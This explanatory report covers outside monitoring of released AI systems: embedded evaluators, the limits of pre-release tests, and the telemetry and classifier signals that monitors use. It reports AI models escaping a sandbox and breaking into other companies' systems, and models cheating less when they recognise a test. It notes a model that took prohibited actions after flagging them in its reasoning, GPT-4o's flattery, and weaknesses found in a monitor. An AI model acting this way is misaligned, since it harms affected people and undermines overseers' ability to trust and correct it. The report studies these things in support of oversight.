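# Continuous monitoring of released AI systems by outside organisations working inside the developer

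## What is continuous outside monitoring of a released AI system?

Continuous outside monitoring of a released AI system means that an organisation independent of the developer follows the system for as long as the public uses it. The monitor works from records of real use and reports of failures. In the fullest form, the monitor's staff are also "embedded", meaning they work inside the developer, on its devices and alongside its employees.

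Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models have mostly limited outsiders to pre-release evaluations, each a single test of one fixed version. In 2026 some also let outside researchers into their offices. Almost all of this new access concerns how the companies train models and use them internally, so it has added little outside scrutiny of the systems the public uses.

### One model, before and after release

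OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tests its models extensively before release, and outsiders do further testing. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined OpenAI's 2026 model GPT-5.6 Sol in June through an API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another. METR received the final checkpoint (the saved state of the trained model), a variant without the usual safety restrictions, and the raw chain of thought, the working text a model writes before it answers. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

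Those are ordinary terms. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessors sign such agreements, that it reviews their publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and that it offers to pay them regardless of what they find. It also works with government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain.

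A released AI product combines a model with instructions, filters and tools, which the developer can adjust until the last moment before release. OpenAI made such late adjustments with an earlier model, GPT-5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly run the tests that would have verified the final configuration. Outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's report that it had fixed the issue and that its own red-teaming campaigns (deliberate attempts to break the safeguards) had confirmed the fix.

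Six months after release, an AI product and the ways people use it may have changed several times. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks". The developer can still monitor the product through its own logs. Journalists, academics and customers can probe the chatbot through the same interface as everyone else, and users complain when something goes wrong. But the outside organisation that tested the model before release has usually moved on to the next one. For example, METR's dated list of its work has one entry on GPT-5.6 Sol, from 26 June, and no second report on the model up to early November. METR had agreed to a pre-release evaluation and delivered one, but nobody outside OpenAI was responsible for following the model afterwards.

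### Four choices inside one phrase

People who argue about "independent oversight" of AI often mean different things by it, because the phrase covers four choices that a developer or a government can make separately.

Monitoring arrangements differ in who does the checking, which can be the developer, an outside organisation or a government. The developer can see the most but has an obvious interest in the result. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argued in a September 2026 essay that the US government lacks the expertise to place its own people inside AI companies, and that doing so would be too intrusive. He prefers outside organisations that report to the government when it asks.

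A check can happen once, at regular intervals, after a trigger such as a serious incident, or continuously. Continuous monitoring means that the monitor stays in place and updates its conclusions as the system changes. It does not require anyone to read conversations around the clock.

An outside monitor can test a system through a public interface or an API, or it can work inside the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which evaluators typically sit in the developer's offices and get "employee-like access", comparable to that of the developer's own staff who do similar risk assessments. They can interview engineers, read internal documents and follow up on an odd result the same day. Working on site does not guarantee this access, however. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed in November 2026 to work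 on site at OpenAI, but said when announcing the agreement that its access was not "employee-like".

Finally, the monitor may examine the training of a model, the developer's internal use of it (to write code, run experiments or supervise other models), or the released product. A model can cause harm in any of these settings, and evidence from one is of limited use in judging the others. For example, an evaluator's finding that OpenAI can catch a misbehaving agent in its own research cluster does not establish that OpenAI would notice a chatbot giving bad medical advice to the public.

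A developer that studies its own traffic monitors its released product continuously, but it is not an outside organisation. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol independently, but only once, and remotely. A company can also truthfully announce that independent evaluators have moved into its offices without letting any outsider see more of its public product than before.

### The raw material

Monitoring a released system requires telemetry, which is the data a live system records about its own use, such as logs, tool calls, safety flags and version changes. Pre-release tests do not produce this data. A single record might show that one version of a chatbot searched the web four times before answering a question one afternoon, and that a safety filter flagged the answer.

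A malfunction notice is a report from a user, a business customer or the developer that a particular system failed or nearly failed. For example, a pharmacy chain that runs its helpline on the chatbot might tell the developer that the assistant has twice suggested an adult dose for a child since Tuesday's update, and that a pharmacist caught the error both times. Telemetry might contain nothing unusual about those conversations, because the system ran normally and only someone who knew about doses could see the mistake.

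In other industries, collecting and analysing such evidence after a product goes on sale is called post-market surveillance. A drug trial with three thousand volunteers will probably miss a side effect that affects one patient in fifty thousand, so regulators keep gathering doctors' reports once the drug is in pharmacies. Passive surveillance means waiting for people to send reports, while active surveillance means searching health records (or, for a chatbot, usage records) for problems nobody has reported.

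A monitor needs a denominator, the amount of use against which it counts failures. Forty notices about wrong doses from a chatbot would be alarming if it had answered a thousand questions about doses, but much less so if it had answered ten million. An outside group could collect malfunction notices without the developer's help, but not the denominator, because the developer holds the usage records. This is the plainest reason for a monitor to want access from inside the developer.

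### How the idea reached AI companies

The proposal predates the incidents that made it popular. In 2020, according to Charnock and colleagues, a group led by Miles Brundage suggested giving auditors privileged, secure access to confidential information so that they could verify developers' claims. In January 2025 METR argued that testing before public deployment was not an adequate framework for managing AI risk, and a year later Brundage and dozens of co-authors set out a full scheme for auditing frontier companies. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

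Outside organisations began this work in the spring of 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. In March, a METR employee also spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues count this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. METR gave Anthropic a 26-page report, and only some of METR's own staff received a redacted copy (METR, 2026).

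In July, OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing, and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its internal models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and a similar report about Meta followed in August. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what its agents had done. All these incidents arose in the companies' own testing. The evaluation group Apollo Research concluded in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a test of the finished model shortly before release could not have caught a problem that arose much earlier in development.

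On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei proposed using embedded evaluators to verify such a slowdown. They would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised employee-like access the same day, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support.

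The pledges thus answered worries about runaway development and misbehaving internal agents, neither of which is mainly about released products. More than a hundred signatories of AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, also wanted embedded evaluators to examine deployment practices and significant incidents of real-world harm. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the companies' commitment as access to "training, evaluation, and deployment".

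### What the arrangements of 2026 cover

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. It also named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presented pilots with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the scope of their respective pilots. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's plans for METR and Goodfire and objects that the pilots as a whole fall short of Altman's pledge.

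The table sorts these arrangements, and the earlier ones, by the choices they make. An outside organisation does the checking in every row.

| Arrangement | When | From where | What |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Once, before release | API | A model awaiting release |
| METR on four developers' agents, February to March | Once, over one month | API | Internal use |
| METR at Anthropic, March | Once, for three weeks | Embedded | Monitoring of internal agents |
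| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Once, for six days, after an incident | Embedded | Behaviour of internal agents |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, October report | Once, for three weeks | Access to an internal system | Monitoring of internal agents |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Ongoing | Embedded, employee-like access | Risks of building frontier models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November | Four months | Embedded, limited access | Training, evaluations, internal use |
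| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Six weeks | Embedded, limited access | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| METR and Goodfire at OpenAI, announced November | Pilot phase | Embedded | Training runs; for METR, also OpenAI's monitors |

None of the pilots clearly covers live public traffic. OpenAI says of its own pilots, in a sentence Mowshowitz quotes, that the initial assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". Transluce's agreement for its pilot lets it publish results only on released models, but those results will come from tests that Transluce runs or reviews, not from the public's use of the models.

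It is unclear whether the METR team at Anthropic counts as continuous outside monitoring of a released system. The team is independent, works continuously and has access close to that of the company's own risk staff, which could in principle include records of public use. But Anthropic describes the purpose as conclusions about "the risks involved in building our models", and METR has committed to publishing risk assessments, which is different from following a product week by week.

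Part of this tilt is deliberate. Charnock and colleagues also restrict their proposals to internal use. Their reasons are that its risks are urgent and can appear without warning, that the early pilots have shown such reviews to be feasible, and that nobody can assess these risks properly without employee-like access. The last reason is weaker for a released chatbot, which anyone can test from outside. But to see how millions of people fare with it, an outsider depends on the developer about as much as for anything in the table.

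### The full combination

In continuous outside monitoring, an independent organisation works inside the developer with employee-like access and tracks the released product through telemetry and malfunction notices for as long as the product is in use.

Suppose a developer updates its chatbot on a Monday. By Thursday, safety flags on medical questions have risen from two per thousand conversations to three, and two hospitals have reported wrong doses in the chatbot's answers. An embedded monitor can look up which version produced the faulty answers, check whether the rise could be due to chance, ask the engineer responsible what the update changed, and run the same questions on the old and new versions. A tester with only API access might not know the chatbot had been updated.

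Brundage and colleagues propose automated monitoring only for things that change fast, such as the behaviour of the API or drift in its configuration. Things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, would get periodic deep reviews, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Each finding would state the assumptions it rests on and lapse automatically when one of them stopped being true. The reporting rules could come from the proposals for internal use. Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports at least every quarter, with the evaluator in editorial control and the developer entitled only to remove sensitive information before publication.

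Some of the people who most want outsiders inside AI companies would have them focus on something other than released systems. Leicht wants permanent observers in the company's chat channels and cafeteria, but he wants them to watch the company rather than its products, because the decisive moment for intervention may come long before release. Krywko reports a related disagreement about sampling models' behaviour. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that test environments cannot be trusted alone and that an auditor must find a way to sample a model when it does not detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is not convinced by sampling random interactions, which he says "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

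Steinhardt is right that surveillance of a product in use finds harm after it has begun, which is too late if an agent breaks out of a sandbox. But other harms may be impossible to detect earlier. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should cover risks from what they call emergent social phenomena, such as addiction to AI or the facilitation of self-harm. A person comes to depend on a chatbot over months of conversation, which is too long to observe in a test that ends on release day.

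## What does a single evaluation before release miss?

Outside evaluators have had from less than a week to more than 20 business days with a model before its release, and they usually answer a narrow question. For Claude Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's most capable models, METR (2026) had ten business days of API access. It relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own, and it assessed only how well the model could do AI research and development. METR (2026) later examined an early snapshot of the successor, Mythos 5.2, and recorded its observations on 23 September, 47 days before Anthropic released the model.

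METR is open about these limits. More time and more questions would help, but only with some of what such a check misses.

### Failures too rare to show up in tests

If a tester holds n conversations with a chatbot and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still be above zero. A short calculation gives how high it could be.

If each conversation fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all n go well is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

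(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So n × p is about 3, and the bound is

p ≈ 3/n

When an evaluation finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about three divided by the number of tests, which statisticians call the rule of three. Ten thousand clean tests of a chatbot are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000. If the chatbot then holds 10 million conversations a day, it could fail 3,000 times a day. The real number may be much lower, or zero. But lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 30 million clean tests, as many conversations as the product holds in three days.

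Even this is generous to the tester, because the formula assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Neither is usually true. Anthropic had a suite of tests for extreme misbehaviour such as blackmail, and its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 (the report a developer publishes with a model), which Willison (2025) quotes, describes the suite as many similar variants of three core scenarios. If a model treats all the variants of a scenario alike, a thousand clean runs may be worth little more than three. Three independent clean tests leave open a failure rate of up to 63%. (The exact formula gives this figure; the 3/n shortcut works only for large n.)

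The rule understates what testing can find, because red-teamers look for failures deliberately rather than sampling conversations at random. A skilled attacker may find in an afternoon a weakness that ordinary users would hit once in a million conversations. But red-teaming can't measure how often a failure occurs in ordinary use. Live traffic has enough conversations to estimate that rate, although someone still has to identify the failures.

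### Uses and users the tests left out

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic, so that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew beforehand. Its offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update because the users in the trial liked the model.

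The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints soon afterwards that ChatGPT was endorsing delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI was also watching usage and feedback, and by Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places ahead of every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, and ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

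The A/B test was a poor safeguard against this fault. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and it believes this helped push the model towards flattery. The test relied partly on the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on it.

OpenAI also admitted that it had not paid much attention to people using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen less of a year earlier. This use made the model's flattery a more serious fault, because flattering someone about a plan to break with their family can do much more harm than flattering them about a poem.

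Testers can overlook people as well as uses. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that developers test with a cognitively typical adult in mind. It collects incidents involving other users, including a ten-year-old whom a voice assistant told in 2021 to touch a coin to a live plug. A company's red team consists mostly of adult technical professionals, who will recognise manipulation in a message that a child would take for friendly chat.

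This is partly an argument for better tests. Now that developers know children use chatbots, they can simulate a child before release, and Williams and Scurrell propose simulations and expert red-teaming alongside monitoring. But developers can only simulate the kinds of user they have thought of. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, gives three reasons for monitoring after release: unforeseen outputs, unexpected consequences, and the need to confirm that a system works in real settings as it did in controlled ones.

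### Changes after the test

Before this GPT-4o update, OpenAI had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in under a year. It did not announce this one in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. An outside evaluation of GPT-4o from May 2024 would have described a chatbot that behaved differently from the updated one.

Sometimes the model stays the same but the servers and software that run it develop faults. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) dates the first of three such faults to 5 August 2025, when it affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the faults together sent requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code into answers, and made the system choose poorer responses more often. Users began complaining in early August,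 but Anthropic found the complaints hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback and started investigating only late in the month, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports, from the company's account, that 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went wrong in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic announced on 12 September, in its public incident log *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes. It rolled out fixes between 2 and 18 September, so correction took about six weeks from the first fault. Anthropic conceded that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. No pre-release evaluation of Sonnet 4 could have helped, because its findings would have remained true of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) while thousands of people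 were getting worse responses.

A similar thing happened in spring 2026 to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which was already publicly available. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | In effect, 2026 | What Anthropic's checks had shown |
|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high reasoning effort by default | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly lower intelligence, much shorter waits on most tasks |
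| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions | 26 March to 10 April | No problem: the code passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test |
| A line in the system prompt limiting the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | No loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing |

The changes affected different users at different times, so they looked like a vague general decline. Neither Anthropic's own use of Claude Code nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first. Anthropic says users made it possible to find and fix the faults by sending feedback or posting examples that engineers could reproduce.

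The API worked normally throughout these weeks, so an outside evaluator who tested the same models through it, as METR does before a release, would have found nothing wrong. The damage was mostly bad code and wasted time, but developers run safety measures in the same layers of the product. For example, when Anthropic's filters flagged a prompt to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company's apps had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer it instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that the same prompt got a refusal through the API. A fault in that routing could expose the public to answers that no tester had seen.

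Better testing of each change would have caught some of this. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations on the line about length, one showed a 3% drop, and OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy. The UK AI Security Institute suggests retesting a released system after significant changes, such as a new tool, a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or specialised training. This is sensible for changes that look significant, but OpenAI thought its update was subtle, and Anthropic introduced a bug by accident.

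### Harm that builds up over months

An A/B test measures what people like in the short term. OpenAI said in its first statement on GPT-4o that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Williams and Scurrell name emotional dependency, the loss of skills that people hand over to AI, and gradually misplaced trust in it as harms that develop this way. They say that tests which score the content of individual answers cannot detect such harms even in principle. Each answer may be fine while dependency grows over many evenings of conversation, or while a trainee never learns to do the work alone. The evidence for these harms is uneven. They cite deaths and lawsuits involving teenagers and companion chatbots, but present the loss of skills among people still learning them as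 a hypothesis to test.

A developer could in theory run a trial lasting many months before release, as drug companies do, but the pace of the industry makes this hard. METR published its summaries on Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 ten weeks apart, so a six-month trial of the older model would have lasted longer than that model's time as the newest version. Following people after release is more realistic, and Williams and Scurrell suggest measures such as session length, how often users return, and the ratio of their contact with AI to their contact with people. Usage records contain the first two but not the third, so a lonely person who talks to a chatbot for four hours a night looks much like a satisfied customer in the logs.

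### Models that recognise a test

Testing relies on a model behaving the same way in the test as it will in use. Many current models can distinguish testing from use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell evaluations from real use. They showed each model 746 records of conversations and software tasks, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each record was. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model tested in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families did best in its family. The top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, is now several releases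 old.

The study shows what models can do when asked, but not that they consider the question unprompted or behave differently as a result. There is newer but more limited evidence for both. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 reports an audit in which an investigator uses tools that read the model's internal states, and a second model judges whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this happened in 43% of the audit's transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema complains, the system card offers little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

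*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that put two Claude models in a situation that tempted them to cheat on a task. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the older Fable 5.1, the line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). The work took a couple of days and used a single artificial environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the pattern holds elsewhere, an evaluator whose tests are easy to recognise could underestimate cheating by a factor of about five.

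Other findings are more reassuring. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal states largely distinguished tests from real use, but that the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. The effect probably varies from model to model, so it is hard for an evaluator to judge how much it matters in a model they are testing for the first time.

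Anthropic withheld the full findings of its blackmail suite for Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked that it was in a test. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a later Claude system card, which reports that Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately when Anthropic suppressed one of that model's internal signals of test awareness, a check that an evaluator with only API access cannot perform.

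Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from real conversations. Li and colleagues examined one such method, in which a tester removes the last answer from a real exchange and lets the new model write its own. Traces of the original model remained even after the researchers had replaced nine messages. Monitoring a released system avoids this problem because the conversations are real and there is no test to recognise, but real people bear the consequences when the model misbehaves.

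### What only a check before release can do

Monitoring finds harm only after it has begun, so it suits faults that a developer can reverse. If a model writes bad code or flatters users excessively, the developer can apologise and restore the old version, but that would not undo the harm if the model had helped someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers. The first such case may be the one that matters, so it would be absurd to wait for enough cases to estimate a rate.

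A check before release lets a developer choose its safeguards, or decide not to release, while that choice still protects everyone. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. Tests can establish capabilities fairly well, because a single success proves that a model can do something. A failure proves less, since the tester may not have tried hard enough or the model may have underperformed on purpose.

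The case is stronger still for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. After release, nobody controls every copy. People can run the model on their own machines, out of reach of the developer's logs, so an outside monitor embedded at the developer would see none of that use. The developer also couldn't withdraw a faulty version. As a commentator quoted by the Marketing AI Institute said of the GPT-4o affair, "If this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back." The developer can publish a better version, but the old one stays in circulation.

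### Could monitoring replace the earlier check?

The argument for replacing pre-release evaluation has some merit. The tests are narrow, models increasingly detect them, and the product changes soon after release. For mild and reversible faults, a developer may learn more from releasing an update to a few users and watching closely than from another month of testing.

But the cases above also show that monitoring can be slow to find problems. OpenAI and Anthropic were both monitoring their released products, with full access to their own systems. OpenAI took about three days to recognise an obvious change in ChatGPT's personality, and Anthropic took weeks to find faults that its customers were complaining about. An outside monitor might have taken the complaints more seriously, but it would have faced the same confusing data. Rao and colleagues describe the methods for monitoring deployed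 AI as nascent and scattered.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited use by the company's own staff exposed failures in a long-running model that its tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and restored access once it had improved the model and its safeguards. It concluded that "pre-deployment evaluations remain essential", although use reveals behaviour they miss. Because the model had not been released, OpenAI only had to switch it off for a small group of employees. A pause would be far more disruptive for a product with millions of customers, and impossible for a model whose weights had been published.

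The case for replacing one-off evaluation is strongest for models that would keep learning from their users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that an evaluation of such a model would describe something that no longer existed. It lists ongoing monitoring in place of one-time approval among the possible responses, but notes that the model could learn from the evaluations how to pass them. When the essay appeared in January 2026, frontier models did not yet learn this way at scale.

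For models with fixed weights, a monitor can also use the pre-release evaluation as a baseline, comparing how often the released system and the version that passed get the same questions wrong.

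## Which signals from a live system can a monitor use?

A monitor needs records of what a released system is doing now to compare it with the version that passed its tests, and these records may be spread across several companies. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides the data into three kinds. Integration and usage data describe how much a model is used, and in which industries and places. The model's host, the company whose servers run it, usually holds these data. Application data describe what people do inside a particular product, including their conversations, and usually come from whoever built the product. Impact and incident data describe how this use affects people. Researchers often have to gather these by observation, for example through surveys or public reports of harm.

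For ChatGPT, OpenAI develops and hosts the model and builds the product, so it has nearly all the signals of the first two kinds. The language-learning company Duolingo built a product on OpenAI's GPT-4. Duolingo collects the conversations, and OpenAI processes them for a customer that expects confidentiality. Microsoft hosts a model from the French developer Mistral, so another company stands between Mistral and the users. A monitor embedded at a developer will therefore see the most when the developer also runs the product.

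The table lists seven signals that such a monitor could use. Some of the distortions in the last column could happen by accident.

| Signal | Who usually holds it | What it misses | How a developer could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage volumes and types | Host | Whether the answers were any good | Counting automated traffic as ordinary use, which makes failure rates look lower |
| Sampled conversations | Product builder, often also the host | What the person did next | Sampling an untypical week or leaving out some customers |
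| The model's written reasoning | Host | Anything that influenced the model but that it did not write down | Training the model until its reasoning looks harmless |
| Tool calls by agents | Whoever runs the agent, sometimes only the customer | Why the agent acted, and what its action led to | Logging only the calls that pass through its own servers |
| Safety-classifier flags | Developer or host | Harms that the classifier was not built to find | Raising the score at which a conversation counts as suspect |
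| Account bans | Product builder or host | Offenders nobody caught, or who came back under a new name | Searching less hard for misuse |
| Version and configuration records | Developer, host and product builder, each for its own part | Faults that nobody recorded as a change | Leaving out changes it considers minor |

### Usage counts and conversations

Monitors need usage counts to calculate failure rates. Counts broken down by type of use also show where a failure would matter most. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) summarises a Stanford lab's study of about 250,000 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. In over half of them, people gave Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, although earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. They were most likely to give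 Claude this work when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. A monitor might therefore check legal answers before those on low-stakes topics such as recipes.

The conversations themselves are much more informative, because they contain both the question and the answer, so an expert can judge whether the answer was right. But people tell chatbots about their illnesses and their employers' secrets, and even a large staff could read only a tiny fraction of the conversations.

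One way to avoid the privacy problem is to use only conversations that people have agreed to share. Stein and colleagues list such logs as useful data, but warn that people's awareness of sharing biases the sample. Anthropic ran into a related problem with WildChat, a public collection of real chats that leans towards casual and creative use. Outside researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, and some that worked well there gave misleading categories on Claude's own traffic.

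### Reasoning and tool calls

An agent that books travel or repairs software leaves a record of its tool calls, including the files it opened, the commands it ran and the sites it visited. This record shows what the agent did, even if the agent later told the user something different. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask how much an application uses tools, as a rough measure of how far it can act on its own.

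Tool calls don't show whether an agent broke a rule knowingly, but written reasoning sometimes does. The UK AI Security Institute used a language model as a monitor to read the full sequence of reasoning and actions in its evaluations and label any cheating. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much cheating the monitor missed by running it on cases that people had already identified. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol, in hacking exercises, raised concerns in its reasoning about prohibited actions and then took those actions anyway.

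This evidence comes from tests rather than public traffic, and the institute treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed cases. The same kind of monitor could analyse live agents' records if the company running them keeps both the reasoning and the actions and gives the monitor access to them together.

### Flags, bans and records of changes

Safety classifiers are automated filters that score conversations for signs of forbidden content. Their flags are easy to count, so a jump on the day after an update is a useful early hint of a problem. But a change in the users, the model or the classifier can move the flag rate.

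Anthropic compared its classifiers with a Claude model that rated conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they seemed (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024, *Clio*). For each group of similar conversations, the researchers compared the average rating with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so each measure accounted for about half of the variation in the other.

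The classifiers wrongly flagged advice on job applications, programming questions that touched on security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. In a group of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, they flagged 60% of conversations. The model may have refused the requests that the classifiers missed. The classifiers were checked against another Claude model, so a person would still have to decide which was right when the two disagreed.

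Bans are a less direct measure of harm, because they record what a company decided to do about an account. Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic removed a network of accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, and Anthropic noticed the abuse only when it looked at many accounts together. Its number of bans rose because it had found a better way to search. Stein and colleagues point out that companies that must report how much misuse they find have a reason to find less.

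Records of versions and settings help a monitor to interpret all the other signals. If flags rise suddenly, the monitor can first check what changed just before. The records should cover the system prompt, filters and routing as well as the model, since the faults in ChatGPT and Claude described above arose in several of these layers. The software should also generate the records automatically. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which users of the chatbot Grok on the platform X got a modified system prompt. The company blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A log that staff fill in by hand could easily have omitted the two changes blamed on employees.

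### Why companies struggle to use the data they have

Rao and colleagues' NIST report describes obstacles to monitoring deployed systems, drawn from 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with more than 250 participants. Several concern data that exist but are hard to combine. Large AI systems run on many machines, often in different organisations, and each keeps its own logs. When many agents run at once, communication delays make it impossible to record what all of them are doing at the same instant. Developers, hosts and product builders each have only part of the information, and privacy law or promises to business customers may prevent them from pooling it.

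Even a complete log doesn't include the correct answers to users' questions, which a monitor needs to tell whether the system has become less accurate. After release, these answers are often late, expensive or unavailable. Companies also know little about who their users are. One participant said the stakes change when users are children or doctors, but a company has to collect more personal information to find out which users are children.

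Participants wanted the field to think harder about what telemetry reveals about patterns of use, and the report lists this as a gap. They also said that companies have little incentive to report incidents and that comprehensive monitoring is expensive. The report collects what practitioners said and wrote, so it is a good guide to their concerns. It does not measure how common or serious each obstacle is, and some entries are based on one or two remarks.

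### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic built Clio to find patterns in millions of conversations without having people read them. It has five main steps.

1. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions, such as "what task is the user working on?". Its instructions are to leave out private details. A message from a named mother about her son's fever might become "asks about a medicine dose for a child".
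2. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. A standard procedure, k-means, sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of groups, k. It starts with k centres, assigns every embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups settle. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
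4. Claude looks at a sample from each group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information. Clio arranges the remaining groups into broader and narrower topics, which an analyst can browse like a map.

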